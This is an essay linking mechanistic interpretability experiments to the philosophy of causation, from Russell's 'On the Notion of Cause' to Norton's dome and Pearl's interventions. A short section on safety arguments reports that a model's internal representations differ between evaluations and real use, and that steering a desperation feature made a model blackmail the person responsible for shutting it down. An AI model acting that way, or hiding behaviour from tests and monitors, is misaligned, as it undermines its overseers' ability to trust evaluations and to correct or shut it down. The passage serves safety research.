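# Whether internal features cause a neural network's outputs, and which interventions can test it

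## What it means to say that a feature caused an output

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers set during training rather than from rules written by a person. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers design the training but not what the network learns from it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms either. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for those mechanisms.

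Interpretability researchers often state their findings as causal claims. For example, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked the company's model, Claude, for the capital of the state where Dallas lies. Claude answered "Austin", and the researchers found internal activity that seemed to represent Texas. A natural summary would be that the Texas feature caused the answer "Austin". People can mean quite different things by that sentence, and each meaning requires different evidence.

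### Layers, states and features

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them according to fixed numbers called weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers that the network computes along the way are its activations. Weights stay the same from one input to the next once training has ended, while activations change with every input. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write the whole computation as a recursion. With x for the input, aₗ for the activations after layer l, and fₗ for the function that the weights of layer l define:

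a₀ = x, and aₗ = fₗ(aₗ₋₁) for each layer l from 1 to L.

The output is a_L, the activations of the last layer. Each layer depends on the input only through the activations just before it. All the activations at one stage therefore form a state, meaning that they and the weights are enough to compute everything that follows without the input.

Current language models mostly use a design called the transformer, which keeps its state in a residual stream. This is one list of numbers per token position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update as

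hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ).

Here hₗ is the stream after layer l. Attention, Attn, moves information between positions, and h′ₗ is the stream after attention has added its contribution. The MLP transforms each position separately. The stream at any layer is the initial encoding of the text plus everything earlier layers have added. Later layers also read from other positions, so the list at a single position is not a state on its own.

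Many neurons (each one number in the list) respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers who had hoped to read a network one neuron at a time began studying directions instead. A list of d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a particular pattern across many neurons. A feature is a direction, or a subspace spanned by several directions, that someone proposes carries one piece of information. Its strength in a given state is how far the state extends along that direction. The Texas feature would be a direction along which the state extends far when the network is processing something related to Texas.

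In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe that "feature" sometimes means an internal direction and sometimes the thing in the world that the direction represents, such as the state of Texas. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content. A causal claim has to concern the vehicle, because that is the pattern of numbers that enters the computation. Definitions also differ on whether a feature must have causal effects. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be "causally relevant" to its concept, so a direction that failed every causal test would not be a feature. Joshi and colleagues call any subspace a feature and leave experiments to determine its meaning and effects. Experiments can refute the claim that a feature caused an output only under this second definition.

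These experiments are interventions, which change one variable from outside and let the rest of the computation run as usual. Ablation removes a component's activity by setting it to zero or to an average. Activation patching replaces activations from one run with activations recorded in another. For example, the network might process the Dallas question with some activations from a question about San Francisco. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction v to the state h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength.

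### Four readings of one sentence

"The Texas feature caused the answer Austin" has at least four readings.

| Reading | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The feature tends to be active when the answer is Austin | The feature is just as active when the answer is something else |
| Single prompt | On this prompt, changing the feature changes the answer | A rerun with the feature changed still gives Austin |
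| Across prompts | Over a stated set of prompts, changing the feature changes the answers as predicted | The change works for Dallas and fails on most other prompts in the set |
| Mechanism | The network computes the feature from "Dallas" and computes "Austin" from the feature | The edit changes the answer by some other route |

Correlation is the easiest to establish. A researcher records activations over many prompts, or trains a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations. Success means that the activations contain information about the property. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it.

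In language models, too, a feature can be active without affecting the output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of short research notes, describes two features that were both active when a model processed a question about the colour of grass. They were in similar middle layers, fired on the same token and had similar descriptions related to green. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other did nothing, even though its activity alone would have suggested that it contributed to the answer.

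For the single-prompt reading, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, supply a formula. Pick a measure m of the output, such as the probability of "Austin". Let z be the internal variable, z₁ its normal value on prompt x, and z₂ a value that the researcher imposes. The effect is

m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)),

where "do" marks a value set from outside. The answer depends on z₂, and it depends on m, as a version of the Dallas question shows. In *ADAG* (2026), researchers put the question to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and steered groups of features one at a time. Steering a group with the label "western state capitals" left "Austin" at 96.5%. Steering the "Dallas Texas" group left "Austin" in first place, but at 52.7%, with "Oklahoma" at 22.1% and "Atlanta" at 11.8%. Did the Dallas-Texas group cause the answer? If the measure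 is the top answer, this edit gives no sign of it; if it is the probability, the effect is large. Steering yet another group, "capital city first token", put "Texas" on top at 93.4%, so whatever the Texas features contribute, they are not the only thing the answer depends on.

Joshi and colleagues treat causal claims about one particular prompt as more demanding than claims about averages. They follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose ladder of causation runs from association to intervention to counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case. This ranking makes sense in medicine, where no doctor can observe the same patient on the same day both with and without a drug, but researchers can make that comparison in a network. If the edit is fully specified, the single-prompt claim is probably the easiest causal claim to check, because one can rerun the prompt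 with the edit and compare the outputs. A rerun cannot establish which edit counts as "the same run without the Texas feature", which is a strong reason for their requirement that a counterfactual claim specify what stays fixed.

An intervention that changes the answer to one prompt may fail on others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Claude models, computed a direction for each word in the vocabulary that, on average over a thousand texts, raises the model's tendency to produce that word then or later. The study tested these directions on 50 questions with an unspoken middle step. For example, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires "spider", and exchanging the strengths of "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across all 50 questions, with replacement concepts chosen at random from the same category,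 the answer matching the replacement became the model's top answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A harder test made the same swap, such as France for China, under different questions about capital, language or continent. It succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the intervention was twice as strong. Failures were concentrated where the original concept had been only weakly present.

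The study also shows that a feature's effect can depend on the choice of prompts, so a claim about what a feature does across prompts is incomplete unless it names them. The researchers gave a model passages in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, although the "Spanish" direction was about as active there as in the other tasks. An average over both kinds of task would describe neither. Similarly, inhibiting the idle "green" feature did not affect the answer to the question about grass, but when the question was the hex code for green (the code that web pages use for colours), the answer changed to the code for blue.

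Under the mechanism reading, no success rate is enough to show that a feature caused an output. Mueller and colleagues define a mechanism as a causal chain from cause to effect, and for Dallas the chain would run from the city to the state to the capital. An edit might produce the right answer without acting on such a chain. The "spider" direction could contain a little of "8", and "ant" a little of "6", in which case swapping them would insert the answer directly. The swap experiments included a test of this possibility. If the swap inserted the answer directly, swapping the middle concept and swapping the answer itself should take effect at the same depth in the network. Swapping the middle concept took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier, as expected if the network computes the answer in two steps.

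That is good evidence that the middle step is real, but weaker evidence that a given direction is that step, or all of it. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusing requests need not be the only or complete way the model represents refusal. Anthropic concluded that Claude uses Texas as an intermediate step because swapping in California changed the answer to "Sacramento". It also acknowledged that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools.

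Published work does not always distinguish between these readings. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the evidence supported. The count depends on their judgement of what verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" imply. They attribute the gap between claims and evidence more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

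### Causal claims in safety arguments

These distinctions matter most when someone relies on a claim about a network's internal features to decide whether the network is safe. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a model's refusal of a harmful request depended on a concept of toxicity or on a superficial correlate, such as the mention of a demographic group. The two kinds of refusal may look identical in testing, but one that depends on toxicity is much more likely to generalize to other situations.

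Developers have begun to include evidence of this sort in their safety documents. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, describes its use of mechanistic interpretability tools as a first. A year later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 placed its analyses of model internals under the heading of how reliable the alignment assessment is. One worry is that a model may behave well because it has detected a test. Anthropic reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 seemed largely to differ between evaluations and real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. The difference in representations is a correlation. How far a good test result can be trusted depends on how much that difference affects behaviour, which is a causal question.

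Monitoring raises the same issue. Anthropic tested several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a scenario in which an AI assistant facing shutdown could blackmail the person responsible. The model normally refused. The features had similar descriptions, but steering towards one produced blackmail, while steering towards the others had no effect. A monitor built on one of those other features might do little more than flag conversations about desperation. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretability can expose faulty reasoning behind acceptable outputs, but only if its methods find the same mechanisms from run to run and withstand small perturbations.

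### The puzzle

All of this assumes that there is something for a causal statement to be right or wrong about, which is surprisingly hard to see in a neural network. Doctors and economists infer causes from partial records, but the record of a network's computation is complete. Anyone with the weights can list every multiplication and addition between "Dallas" and "Austin", and can repeat the run exactly if the software and any random choices are held fixed. But the recursion that computes each layer's state from the previous one contains no term for cause.

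The arithmetic also doesn't single out the Texas feature. Every activation in a layer is available to the next, and there are endlessly many ways to break a state into directions. If "caused" only means "took part in the calculation", then a vast number of things caused the answer, and saying that the Texas feature caused it is almost uninformative.

Millière and Buckner reply that a complete mathematical description of a language model would be useless as an explanation of what it does in a specific context. They use the term "re-description fallacy" for trying to settle questions about causal organisation by pointing out that the model only multiplies matrices or predicts the next token. On the view they favour, a causal statement describes what would change if someone manipulated a part of the system. This view seems right but incomplete. Anyone can also work out those changes from the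 weights, because the edited run is as easy to compute as the original, so it remains unclear what the causal statement adds.

It is also unclear what could refute the mechanism reading, which is what people usually mean when they say that a feature caused an output. Suppose a researcher ablates the Texas feature and the answer stays "Austin". A defender of the claim can reply that another pathway took over, that the direction was slightly off, or that the edit was too weak. If the answer does change, a sceptic can object that the edit disrupted the network in some unrelated way. Some claims can be clearly refuted. For example, the idle "green" feature did not cause the answer about grass, at least under the edit that the researchers tried. They could conclude this because the prompt, the edit and the expected change were all specific, whereas the mechanism reading offers no single test of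 that kind.

The philosophers Bertrand Russell and John Norton raised the suspicion that a complete description of the physical world leaves no room for causes. The same suspicion arises for neural networks, because a network's weights come closer to a complete set of laws than anything most sciences have.

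## Arguments from physics that causes are not in the laws

In *On the Notion of Cause* (1912), Bertrand Russell proposed that philosophers give up the word "cause". He observed that they treated causation as a basic assumption of science, yet astronomers calculated the motions of the planets without mentioning it. He called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age" that survived, like the monarchy, because people wrongly supposed that it did no harm.

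The absence of the word "cause" from the laws of physics proves little by itself about whether they contain causes. Norton remarks in *Causation as Folk Science* (2003) that someone could describe a bank robbery in detail, including how the robber picked the lock and bagged the cash, without mentioning theft. Russell therefore had to show that the laws contain nothing for the word "cause" to refer to.

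### Russell's argument

After reviewing some dictionary definitions, Russell formulated the law of causality as the claim that, for any event e₁, there is an event e₂ and a time interval τ such that, whenever e₁ occurs, e₂ follows after τ. Here e₁ has to be a kind of event that can happen more than once, such as striking a match, because a law about something that happens only once would give no information.

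The interval τ is there because time is continuous, so no instant comes immediately after another. A cause could leave no gap before its effect only by lasting until the effect begins. If the cause changes during that time, its earlier part could have been different without altering the effect, so only the later part is really the cause. The same reasoning then applies to that later part, without end. If the cause does not change, it would have to stay the same for a while and then suddenly turn into its effect, when it might just as well have done so earlier or not at all. Russell admitted that this was logically possible but found it too strange to accept.

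Separating the cause from the effect creates a different difficulty, because something can prevent the effect in the meantime. If someone puts a penny into a ticket machine, an earthquake can wreck the machine before the ticket comes out, so the penny alone does not guarantee the ticket. We can add to the cause the conditions that there is no earthquake and that nothing else interferes, but every addition makes the cause less likely to happen again. A cause that includes the whole environment guarantees the ticket, but it will almost certainly never recur.

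Russell thought that developed sciences escape this difficulty by giving up on repeated events. What stays the same from case to case is an equation. For bodies with masses mᵢ and positions xᵢ, Newton's law of gravitation gives

d²xᵢ/dt² = Σⱼ G mⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ) / |xⱼ − xᵢ|³, with j running over all the other bodies.

The left side is the acceleration of one body. The right side adds up the pulls of all the others at the same moment, and G is a constant. Given the positions and velocities at one instant, the equation can be used to calculate the positions at any other instant. Russell, who reprinted the paper in *Mysticism and Logic and Other Essays*, wrote that in such a system "there is merely a formula", and nothing that deserves the name of cause or effect.

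The formula also works in both directions. An astronomer can use today's positions and velocities to calculate a past eclipse as easily as a future one. The past determines the future only in the sense that the inputs of a function determine its value, and in that sense the future determines the past as well. Russell argued that causation seems to run one way because we describe causes and effects in unequal detail. Many different things can cause a man's death, because "his death" is a vague description of a small part of the world. But a dose of arsenic has many possible effects if the effect is the state of the whole world five minutes later. He also suspected that people model causes on their own will, imagining that a stone makes a window break much as a person makes an arm move.

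Don Ross and David Spurrett (2007), in *Notions of Cause*, tested Russell's remark that the word "cause" does not appear in advanced science. They searched the online archive of the journal *Science* from October 1995 to June 2003 and found the word in 8,288 documents, about 90 a month. They conclude that Russell was wrong about the word, unless "advanced science" is just a misleading name for fundamental physics. They give this result little weight, because most philosophers of science still agree with him that scientists do not look for events that invariably follow one another. A stronger objection to Russell is their claim that when scientists write about causes, they usually describe how one thing depends on several others, which is the kind of relation that Russell wanted to put in the place of causes.

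People and animals also don't learn about causes by collecting invariable sequences. Rats can learn to avoid a food after a single bout of nausea that began more than an hour after the meal. Children aged three to five can work out how to stop a process that they have only seen running. On this evidence, I think Ross and Spurrett are right that the example of the penny and the earthquake refutes a philosophers' theory of causation but not the everyday notion. Russell accepted that striking a match causes it to light even though damp matches fail. None of this affects his claim that the equations have no direction.

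### Direction and the whole past

Many philosophers of physics still hold that fundamental physics contains no causation. Christopher Gregory Weaver's *Causation in Physics* (2025) argues against them and sets out their reasoning. Causation is asymmetric: if x causes y, then y does not cause x. But Newton's laws allow any motion to run in reverse. A film might show one ball striking another and setting it moving. The laws also permit what the film shows when run backwards, where the second ball's motion leads to the collision. That motion would then be an effect when the film runs forwards and a cause when it runs backwards.

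Weaver replies that there is no contradiction. The reversed film shows a different process, because the velocities point the other way, and a different process can have different causes. Asymmetry only rules out x and y causing each other within the same process. According to Weaver, Matthias Frisch, a philosopher of physics who defends causal reasoning in the field, goes further and argues that assuming a process and its reverse are physically indistinguishable begs the question, since they may differ in their causal structure. Frisch also accepts that nobody can derive that structure from the equations of motion alone.

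These replies make causation compatible with reversible laws, but they do not show that the laws contain it. Weaver tries to show this by treating forces as causes. A force and the acceleration it produces occur at the same instant, so a causal law need not make later states depend on earlier ones. But F = ma is an equation, and an engineer can also use it to calculate the force from a measured acceleration. Treating the force as the cause requires something beyond the equation, perhaps the knowledge that people usually change motions by pushing things. Weaver adds that equations of motion stop being reversible when they include the force that a body's own field exerts on it. This weakens the premise that the laws are reversible, but an equation can distinguish past from future without distinguishing cause from effect.

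Russell's worry about the whole environment also has a modern version, which Weaver takes from the philosopher Hartry Field. According to relativity, nothing travels faster than light, but a pulse of energy could affect a fire in a burning house from any point close enough for light to arrive in time. The laws determine whether the fire goes out only when combined with information about every such point at some earlier time. If everything at those points counts as a cause, then Sam, who prayed for the fire to go out, is no less responsible than Sara, who aimed a hose at it.

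Weaver answers that Field confuses a metaphysical question with a practical one. The full cause of an event may be enormous, and we can pick out the hose with a separate theory of which parts make a difference. This division seems reasonable, but it is a large concession. If the laws alone do not separate the hose from the prayer, the distinction that people most want from the word "cause" has to come from something else.

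### Effective strategies

In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, Nancy Cartwright (1979) agreed with Russell that causal laws can't be derived from what she called laws of association, which state only how often, or how regularly, things go together. But she rejected his view that we can do without causal laws, citing a letter from an insurance company as evidence.

The letter from TIAA, which insured college teachers, said that people with its policies live longer on average than customers of ordinary commercial insurers, but that it would be false to tell Cartwright that owning one would make her live longer. Buying a policy is associated with a long life but is not an effective way to get one, whereas giving up smoking is. Cartwright argued that this difference is an objective fact. Spraying oil on swamps helps to stop malaria and burying contaminated blankets does not, whatever anyone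 believes or wants. She argued that if laws of association were the only laws, nothing in the world would account for the difference.

She made the connection between causes and probabilities precise. Leaving out some refinements, C causes E if and only if

P(E | C, Kⱼ) > P(E | Kⱼ) for every Kⱼ,

where each Kⱼ is one possible combination of the other factors that cause or prevent E, apart from those that C itself brings about. An example with invented numbers shows why the Kⱼ are necessary. Suppose that half of a population smokes, and that 90 percent of smokers exercise but only 10 percent of non-smokers do. Among people who exercise, 10 percent of smokers and 5 percent of non-smokers get heart disease. Among people who do not, the figures are 40 and 30 percent. Smoking is worse in both groups. In the population as a whole, however, 13 percent of smokers get heart disease, against 27.5 percent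 of non-smokers. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Dividing the population more finely does not always help. Cartwright describes the graduate school at Berkeley, which was accused of discrimination because it rejected women more often than men. Most of the 85 departments admitted women at about the same rate as men, but women had tended to apply where rejection rates were high. Dividing the applicants by their skill at roller skating might have produced a similar result, but nobody would have accepted that as a defence, because skating, unlike the choice of department, does not affect an applicant's chances. One therefore has to know some causes before inferring others from probabilities, so the formula cannot define "cause".

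The same factors enter her test of a strategy. Doing S is an effective way to get G in a given situation if

Σⱼ P(G | S, Kⱼ) P(Kⱼ) > Σⱼ P(G | Kⱼ) P(Kⱼ),

where the sums run over the combinations that the situation leaves open. In the invented population, half the people exercise. With smoking as S and heart disease as G, the left side is 25 percent and the right side about 20 percent. Smoking is an effective strategy for getting heart disease, as it should be.

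A follower of Russell could object that Cartwright's laws of association concern populations, whereas Russell's equations concern complete states. With unlimited computing power, someone could use the equations to calculate how long Cartwright lives starting from a state in which she buys the policy, and again from one in which she does not, without using any causal law. But there are a vast number of states in which she buys the policy, and in some of them she is also fitter or richer. The calculation could start from any of them. To find out what the policy does, someone has to decide what to hold fixed between the two calculations, and the equations do not determine that. Cartwright's argument shows that reasoning about what to do needs more than laws of association, but it is less clear that what is missing is another kind of law of nature.

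### Norton's dilemma

Norton argues against causal fundamentalism, his name for the belief that cause and effect govern nature and that each science must find the form this takes in its own subject. He poses a dilemma for it that does not depend on Russell's definition of a cause. If requiring a science to conform to cause and effect restricts its factual content, someone should be able to name a restriction that holds in every science, and every candidate so far has failed. If the requirement restricts nothing, any conceivable science would satisfy it, and "causal" is only an honorary title.

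His case for the first half of the dilemma is mostly historical:

| Proposed restriction | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Processes move towards a goal | Seventeenth-century mechanics explained motion by pushes and collisions instead |
| Nothing acts where it is not | Newton thought action at a distance absurd, but physicists came to accept it in his own theory of gravity |
| The present state fixes the future | On the standard view of quantum theory, a radium-221 atom has a one in two chance of decaying in the next 30 seconds, and no fuller description of the present improves on that |
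| Causes at least fix the probabilities of their effects | Some physical theories allow several futures and supply no probabilities for them |
| A causal process carries a conserved quantity, such as energy | General relativity often provides no definition of the energy of an extended system |

The failure of earlier causal principles doesn't prove that the next one will fail, but it shifts the burden of proof to anyone who claims to know in advance what form physics must take. Physicists use the word "causality" for the rule that nothing travels faster than light, which does restrict what can happen. Norton replies that this rule is a discovery about spacetime and matter, not a general truth about causes. That seems right, because Newton's mechanics has no speed limit, yet philosophers long regarded it as the standard example of a causal theory.

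Frisch offered a more direct challenge, based on a calculation in scattering theory, which describes what happens when waves or particles strike a target. Standard textbooks complete the calculation by appealing to a principle of causality. If they are right to do so, physics itself relies on the principle. Norton answered in 2009 that the physicists had already assumed the fact they needed and then attached causal labels to it, and that the principle itself was either false or too vague to use. The dispute depends on whether reading the assumption causally gives physicists a reason to accept it that they would otherwise lack. Even if it does, Frisch would have shown only that causal reasoning is valuable in physics, not that the laws describe causation. Weaver notes that Frisch's position is compatible with treating causes as instruments of reasoning, though he suspects that real causation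 best explains why such reasoning is useful.

Norton has since softened the other half of the dilemma. In *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2024), he concedes that his earlier wording was too simple, because a label that restricts nothing can still be useful. He compares causal labels to a florist's division of plants into flowers and weeds, which has no deeper basis in botany but helps customers find what they want. Labels are especially helpful if they follow a factual distinction that matters in practice. His example is his own version of the interventionist theory associated with the philosopher James Woodward. This version reserves the word "cause" for what people could in principle manipulate to change something else. Norton still denies that philosophers can discover facts about causes in advance of science.

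### The mass on the dome

Norton's best-known example of a system without causes or probabilities uses nothing beyond Newtonian mechanics. A small mass of one unit sits at the top of a frictionless dome. Let r be its distance from the top, measured along the surface, and let g be the strength of gravity. At distance r, the surface lies h = 2r^(3/2)/(3g) below the top. The force along the surface is d(gh)/dr, which works out as √r, so Newton's second law becomes

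r″ = √r,

where r″ is the acceleration away from the top. If the mass starts at rest at r = 0, one solution is the obvious one, r(t) = 0 for all t. The mass stays where it is. But for any time T, there is another:

r(t) = 0 for t ≤ T, and r(t) = (t − T)⁴/144 for t ≥ T.

Differentiating (t − T)⁴/144 twice gives (t − T)²/12, which is also the square root of (t − T)⁴/144, so the equation holds. In this solution, the mass sits still for a day or a thousand years and then slides off in some direction, although nothing has touched it and nothing around it has changed. Russell had found behaviour very much like this too strange to accept.

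An equation of this type normally has only one solution for a given starting position and velocity. The theorem that guarantees this does not apply here, because it requires the force not to change too abruptly from one place to the next, and √r is infinitely steep at r = 0. Norton makes the result more intuitive by running the motion backwards. A mass pushed up from the rim with exactly enough speed to come to rest at the top of this dome gets there in a finite time and can then stay there for any length of time. Newton's laws also allow the reverse of that motion, in which the mass rests at the top and then leaves. On a hemispherical dome the climb would take forever, so there is no such motion to reverse, and a mass at rest at the top never leaves.

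The physics of the dome also doesn't determine how likely the mass is to move in the next minute. Equal probabilities for each direction seem natural, because the dome is the same on every side. But the same approach fails for the time of departure. If infinitely many one-second intervals are equally likely, each must have probability zero, and the total is then zero instead of one. A rule like the one for radioactive decay, with probability exp(−t/τ) of no movement by time t, avoids this problem. But it requires a value for τ, the average waiting time, and nothing about the dome, the mass or gravity supplies one.

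Norton restates Newton's first law for a single instant: if no net force acts on a body, it does not accelerate. The mass obeys this version, although many readers feel that it must break the usual one, by which a body at rest stays at rest unless a force acts on it. At time T the mass is still at the top, where the force and its acceleration are both zero. At every later moment it is off the top, so a force acts on it, and its acceleration matches that force. There is no first instant of motion at which to look for a cause, because T is the last moment of rest, and for any moment after T there is an earlier one, also after T, when the mass was already moving.

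Henrik Zinkernagel rejects this restatement in *Causal Fundamentalism in Physics* (2009). He regards the original first law as part of the causal core of Newtonian mechanics, and holds that the dome violates it. He also argues that the instantaneous version cannot replace the original. Physicists use unforced motion to define an inertial frame, a frame of reference in which Newton's laws hold, and Zinkernagel thinks an intelligible notion of time also depends on the first law.

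The disagreement is partly about what belongs to Newton's theory. If the theory is only the equation F = ma and a list of forces, it allows the mass to leave the top of the dome. Adding a separate principle that nothing departs from rest without a force to set it off rules this out. Zinkernagel's reading is awkward for defenders of causation, because it puts the causal content in this added principle rather than in the equation of motion. Even if the reading is right, Norton can still cite the decay of radium and the many spacetimes of general relativity in which no single moment contains enough information to fix the future. Determinism would not bring back causes either, since Russell found none in the deterministic equations of gravitation. The dome is also an idealisation, because no surface made of atoms has this exact shape at the very top. It is evidence about what Newton's equations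 permit, and nobody should expect to observe the motion.

### Causes in restricted domains

Norton still does not reject causal claims as false. According to general relativity, gravity is a curvature of spacetime, not a force. But where gravity is weak, as in the solar system, the theory's predictions are very close to Newton's, and the planets move as if a force were pulling them. Heat is similar. Eighteenth-century chemists thought it was a fluid, caloric, which nobody could create or destroy. It is a form of energy, but while it merely flows along a metal bar, its total amount stays constant and it behaves like such a fluid. In a steam engine it no longer does, because heat turns into work.

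Norton's positive thesis is that science recovers causes in the same way. If acid eats holes in a metal foil, it is natural to single out the acid as what produces the holes, and under those conditions the world behaves as if causes were at work. He gives causes a "derivative reality". People did not simply invent them, because the acid's behavior depends on quite particular properties of the underlying physics and chemistry, but they are not among the basic constituents of the world. A causal description even fits the dome after T, when the state at each moment and the force then acting lead to the state a little later. The description fails only when it has to include T itself, because the mass is then in exactly the same state as it was the whole time it sat still.

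Norton acknowledges that the comparison with gravity and heat is weak in one respect, because no theory of causation is as precise as Newton's theory of gravity. The precision of Newton's theory lets a physicist prove that general relativity reproduces it and calculate how large the errors are. People disagree, however, about whether causes must come before their effects, whether they can act at a distance, and whether every event has a cause. Norton likens finding causes in nature to finding pictures in clouds. Different people see different images, though the nose of a face does correspond to a real lobe of the cloud.

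Ross and Spurrett draw a similar conclusion from the other sciences. They think Russell wrongly assumed that physics alone settles what exists, and that this assumption was plausible in 1913 but is not now. Epidemiologists, economists and geologists each have their own ways of identifying causes, and the causal relations they identify do not appear to be versions of a single relation. Ross and Spurrett therefore agree with Russell in rejecting a notion of cause that would unify all of science, but they would keep the word "cause", which he wanted to drop.

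Weaver goes further and argues that experiments reveal causation among the particles of fundamental physics. One of his examples is the cloud chamber, a container of vapour that is about to condense. A charged particle passing through it strips electrons from atoms along its path, and droplets form around the charged atoms, leaving a visible track. In a magnetic field, positively charged particles curve the opposite way from electrons. Carl Anderson's photographs of tracks with this opposite curve gave the decisive evidence for the positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart. According to Weaver, physicists' knowledge of such particles rests partly on seeing the tracks, and seeing something requires a causal chain from the thing seen to the person who sees it. He concludes that electrons must be among the causes.

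This is a serious problem for anyone who denies that causes exist, because they must explain how evidence for physics reaches physicists. It is less of a problem for Norton. The chain from electron to droplet to photograph to eye runs through a carefully arranged apparatus, and he can accept every link as derivatively real. Weaver would need to show that the causal relation appears in the laws that govern the electron, as well as in a correct description of the experiment.

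The case against causation as a fundamental law is still strong, because none of these replies produces a causal principle that every science must obey and that the history of physics has not overturned. The case against causal claims in restricted domains is much weaker, and one of Russell's own remarks helps to explain why. He observed that if gravity grew stronger with distance, the most distant stars would affect the planets most, and nobody could have discovered the law, however regular the world was. Physicists can find laws only because most of the universe makes very little difference to what happens in a small part of it.

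The same fact lets us say that putting a penny in the ticket machine causes a ticket to come out. The machine's surroundings matter, but nearly all of the universe does not, so a cause can include enough to be reliable and still happen again. Ross and Spurrett point out that Russell thought isolated systems helped scientists discover laws but had no importance in a finished science. Someone deciding whether to spray oil on a swamp, however, is asking about such a system, and their answer can be wrong.

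## A network as a sequence of states, and what causes add to that description

Physicists often describe a system by a space of possible states and a rule for moving between them. Each point in the space is one complete condition of the system, and a history of the system is a path from point to point. A neural network fits this description almost perfectly. Write h(l) for the whole state after layer l, over all token positions. The layer-by-layer recursion for a forward pass, which is one run of the network from text to output probabilities, is then

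h(l+1) = f_l(h(l)),

where f_l is the function of the next layer and h(0) is the encoded text. If a model keeps 4,000 numbers at each position and the text has 20 tokens, every state is a point in a space of 80,000 dimensions, and a run through 30 layers is a path of 31 points, each of which fixes all the later ones.

A language model's output also depends on chance, because software usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) treats the network as a deterministic function and sampling as part of the larger system around it. The description can include sampling by adding one more input, a random number u between 0 and 1. If the tokens lie end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each taking up a length equal to its probability, the software outputs the token on which u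 falls. For example, "Austin" might cover the stretch from 0 to 0.9 before an edit to the network and only 0 to 0.5 after it. The model then outputs "Austin" with or without the edit if u is 0.3, but the edit changes the token if u is 0.7. A researcher who uses the same u in both runs can attribute any difference to the edit.

### Which arguments from physics carry over

Russell's worry about causes that include the whole environment applies exactly to networks, because only the whole of h(l) guarantees the output. The state of the world almost certainly never recurs, but a researcher can reproduce a network's state at any time by running the same prompt. Rerunning the Dallas prompt confirms that its states lead to "Austin", but it doesn't show what happens on other prompts, which pass through different states. A claim that covers many prompts needs something that recurs when the whole state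 does not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the interpretability researcher to a physicist who knows every fundamental particle and can move each atom at will. That physicist would still need to explain the weather.

Norton's dome has no counterpart in a network, because f_l assigns exactly one next state to every state. Sampling is also unlike radioactive decay, because u is a number in a computer's memory that anyone with access can record and reuse.

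The argument from reversible laws fails for a different reason, which is that a researcher can infer an earlier state from a later one even when changing the later state would not affect the earlier one. Suppose a toy network adds 1 to its input and then doubles the result, so that h(1) = h(0) + 1 and h(2) = 2h(1). An input of 3 gives 4 and then 8, and someone who sees only the 8 can work back to the 4 and the 3. (Real networks can lose information along the way, but the argument does not depend on that.) Now suppose the researcher sets the values instead of observing them. Setting h(1) to 5 changes h(2) to 10. Setting h(2) to 10 leaves h(1) at 4, because the program has already computed h(1) and does not recompute it.

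A follower of Russell could correctly answer that the equations do not supply this direction. The equation h(2) = 2h(1) is equally true read from right to left. The direction comes from treating it as an instruction to compute the left side from the right, and from the order in which a computer carries out its instructions. But this does little to weaken the causal claim, because the order of computation is a fact about the system that people build and run. It makes a network one of the restricted domains in which Norton accepts causal claims. "Later" therefore refers to the order of computation, not to the layer's number. For example, a sampled token joins the input, so an edit to the last layer at one position can affect the first layer at the next.

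A further argument against causes is that nothing stands outside the universe to intervene in it. Judea Pearl addresses this in the epilogue to *Causality*, where he accepts that the equations of physics are symmetrical. In his view, "A causes B" and "B causes A" differ because they refer to two altered sets of equations, one without the equation for A and the other without the equation for B. In the toy network, setting h(2) to 10 means replacing h(2) = 2h(1) with h(2) = 10 and leaving the equation for h(1) alone. Pearl imagines Russell protesting that there is only one world and so only one set of equations. Pearl concedes the point for a model of the entire universe, in which "causality disappears because interventions disappear". But scientists usually study only a piece of the universe and treat the rest as background, so someone outside that piece can intervene in it.

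A network is unusually easy to separate from the experimenter who intervenes on it, because the experimenter is not among its activations. A single physical model could include the experimenter, the computer and the laboratory, and physical laws would then determine the edit like any other event. The causal claim about the network would still be true, because it concerns only what the network does when something outside it sets a value.

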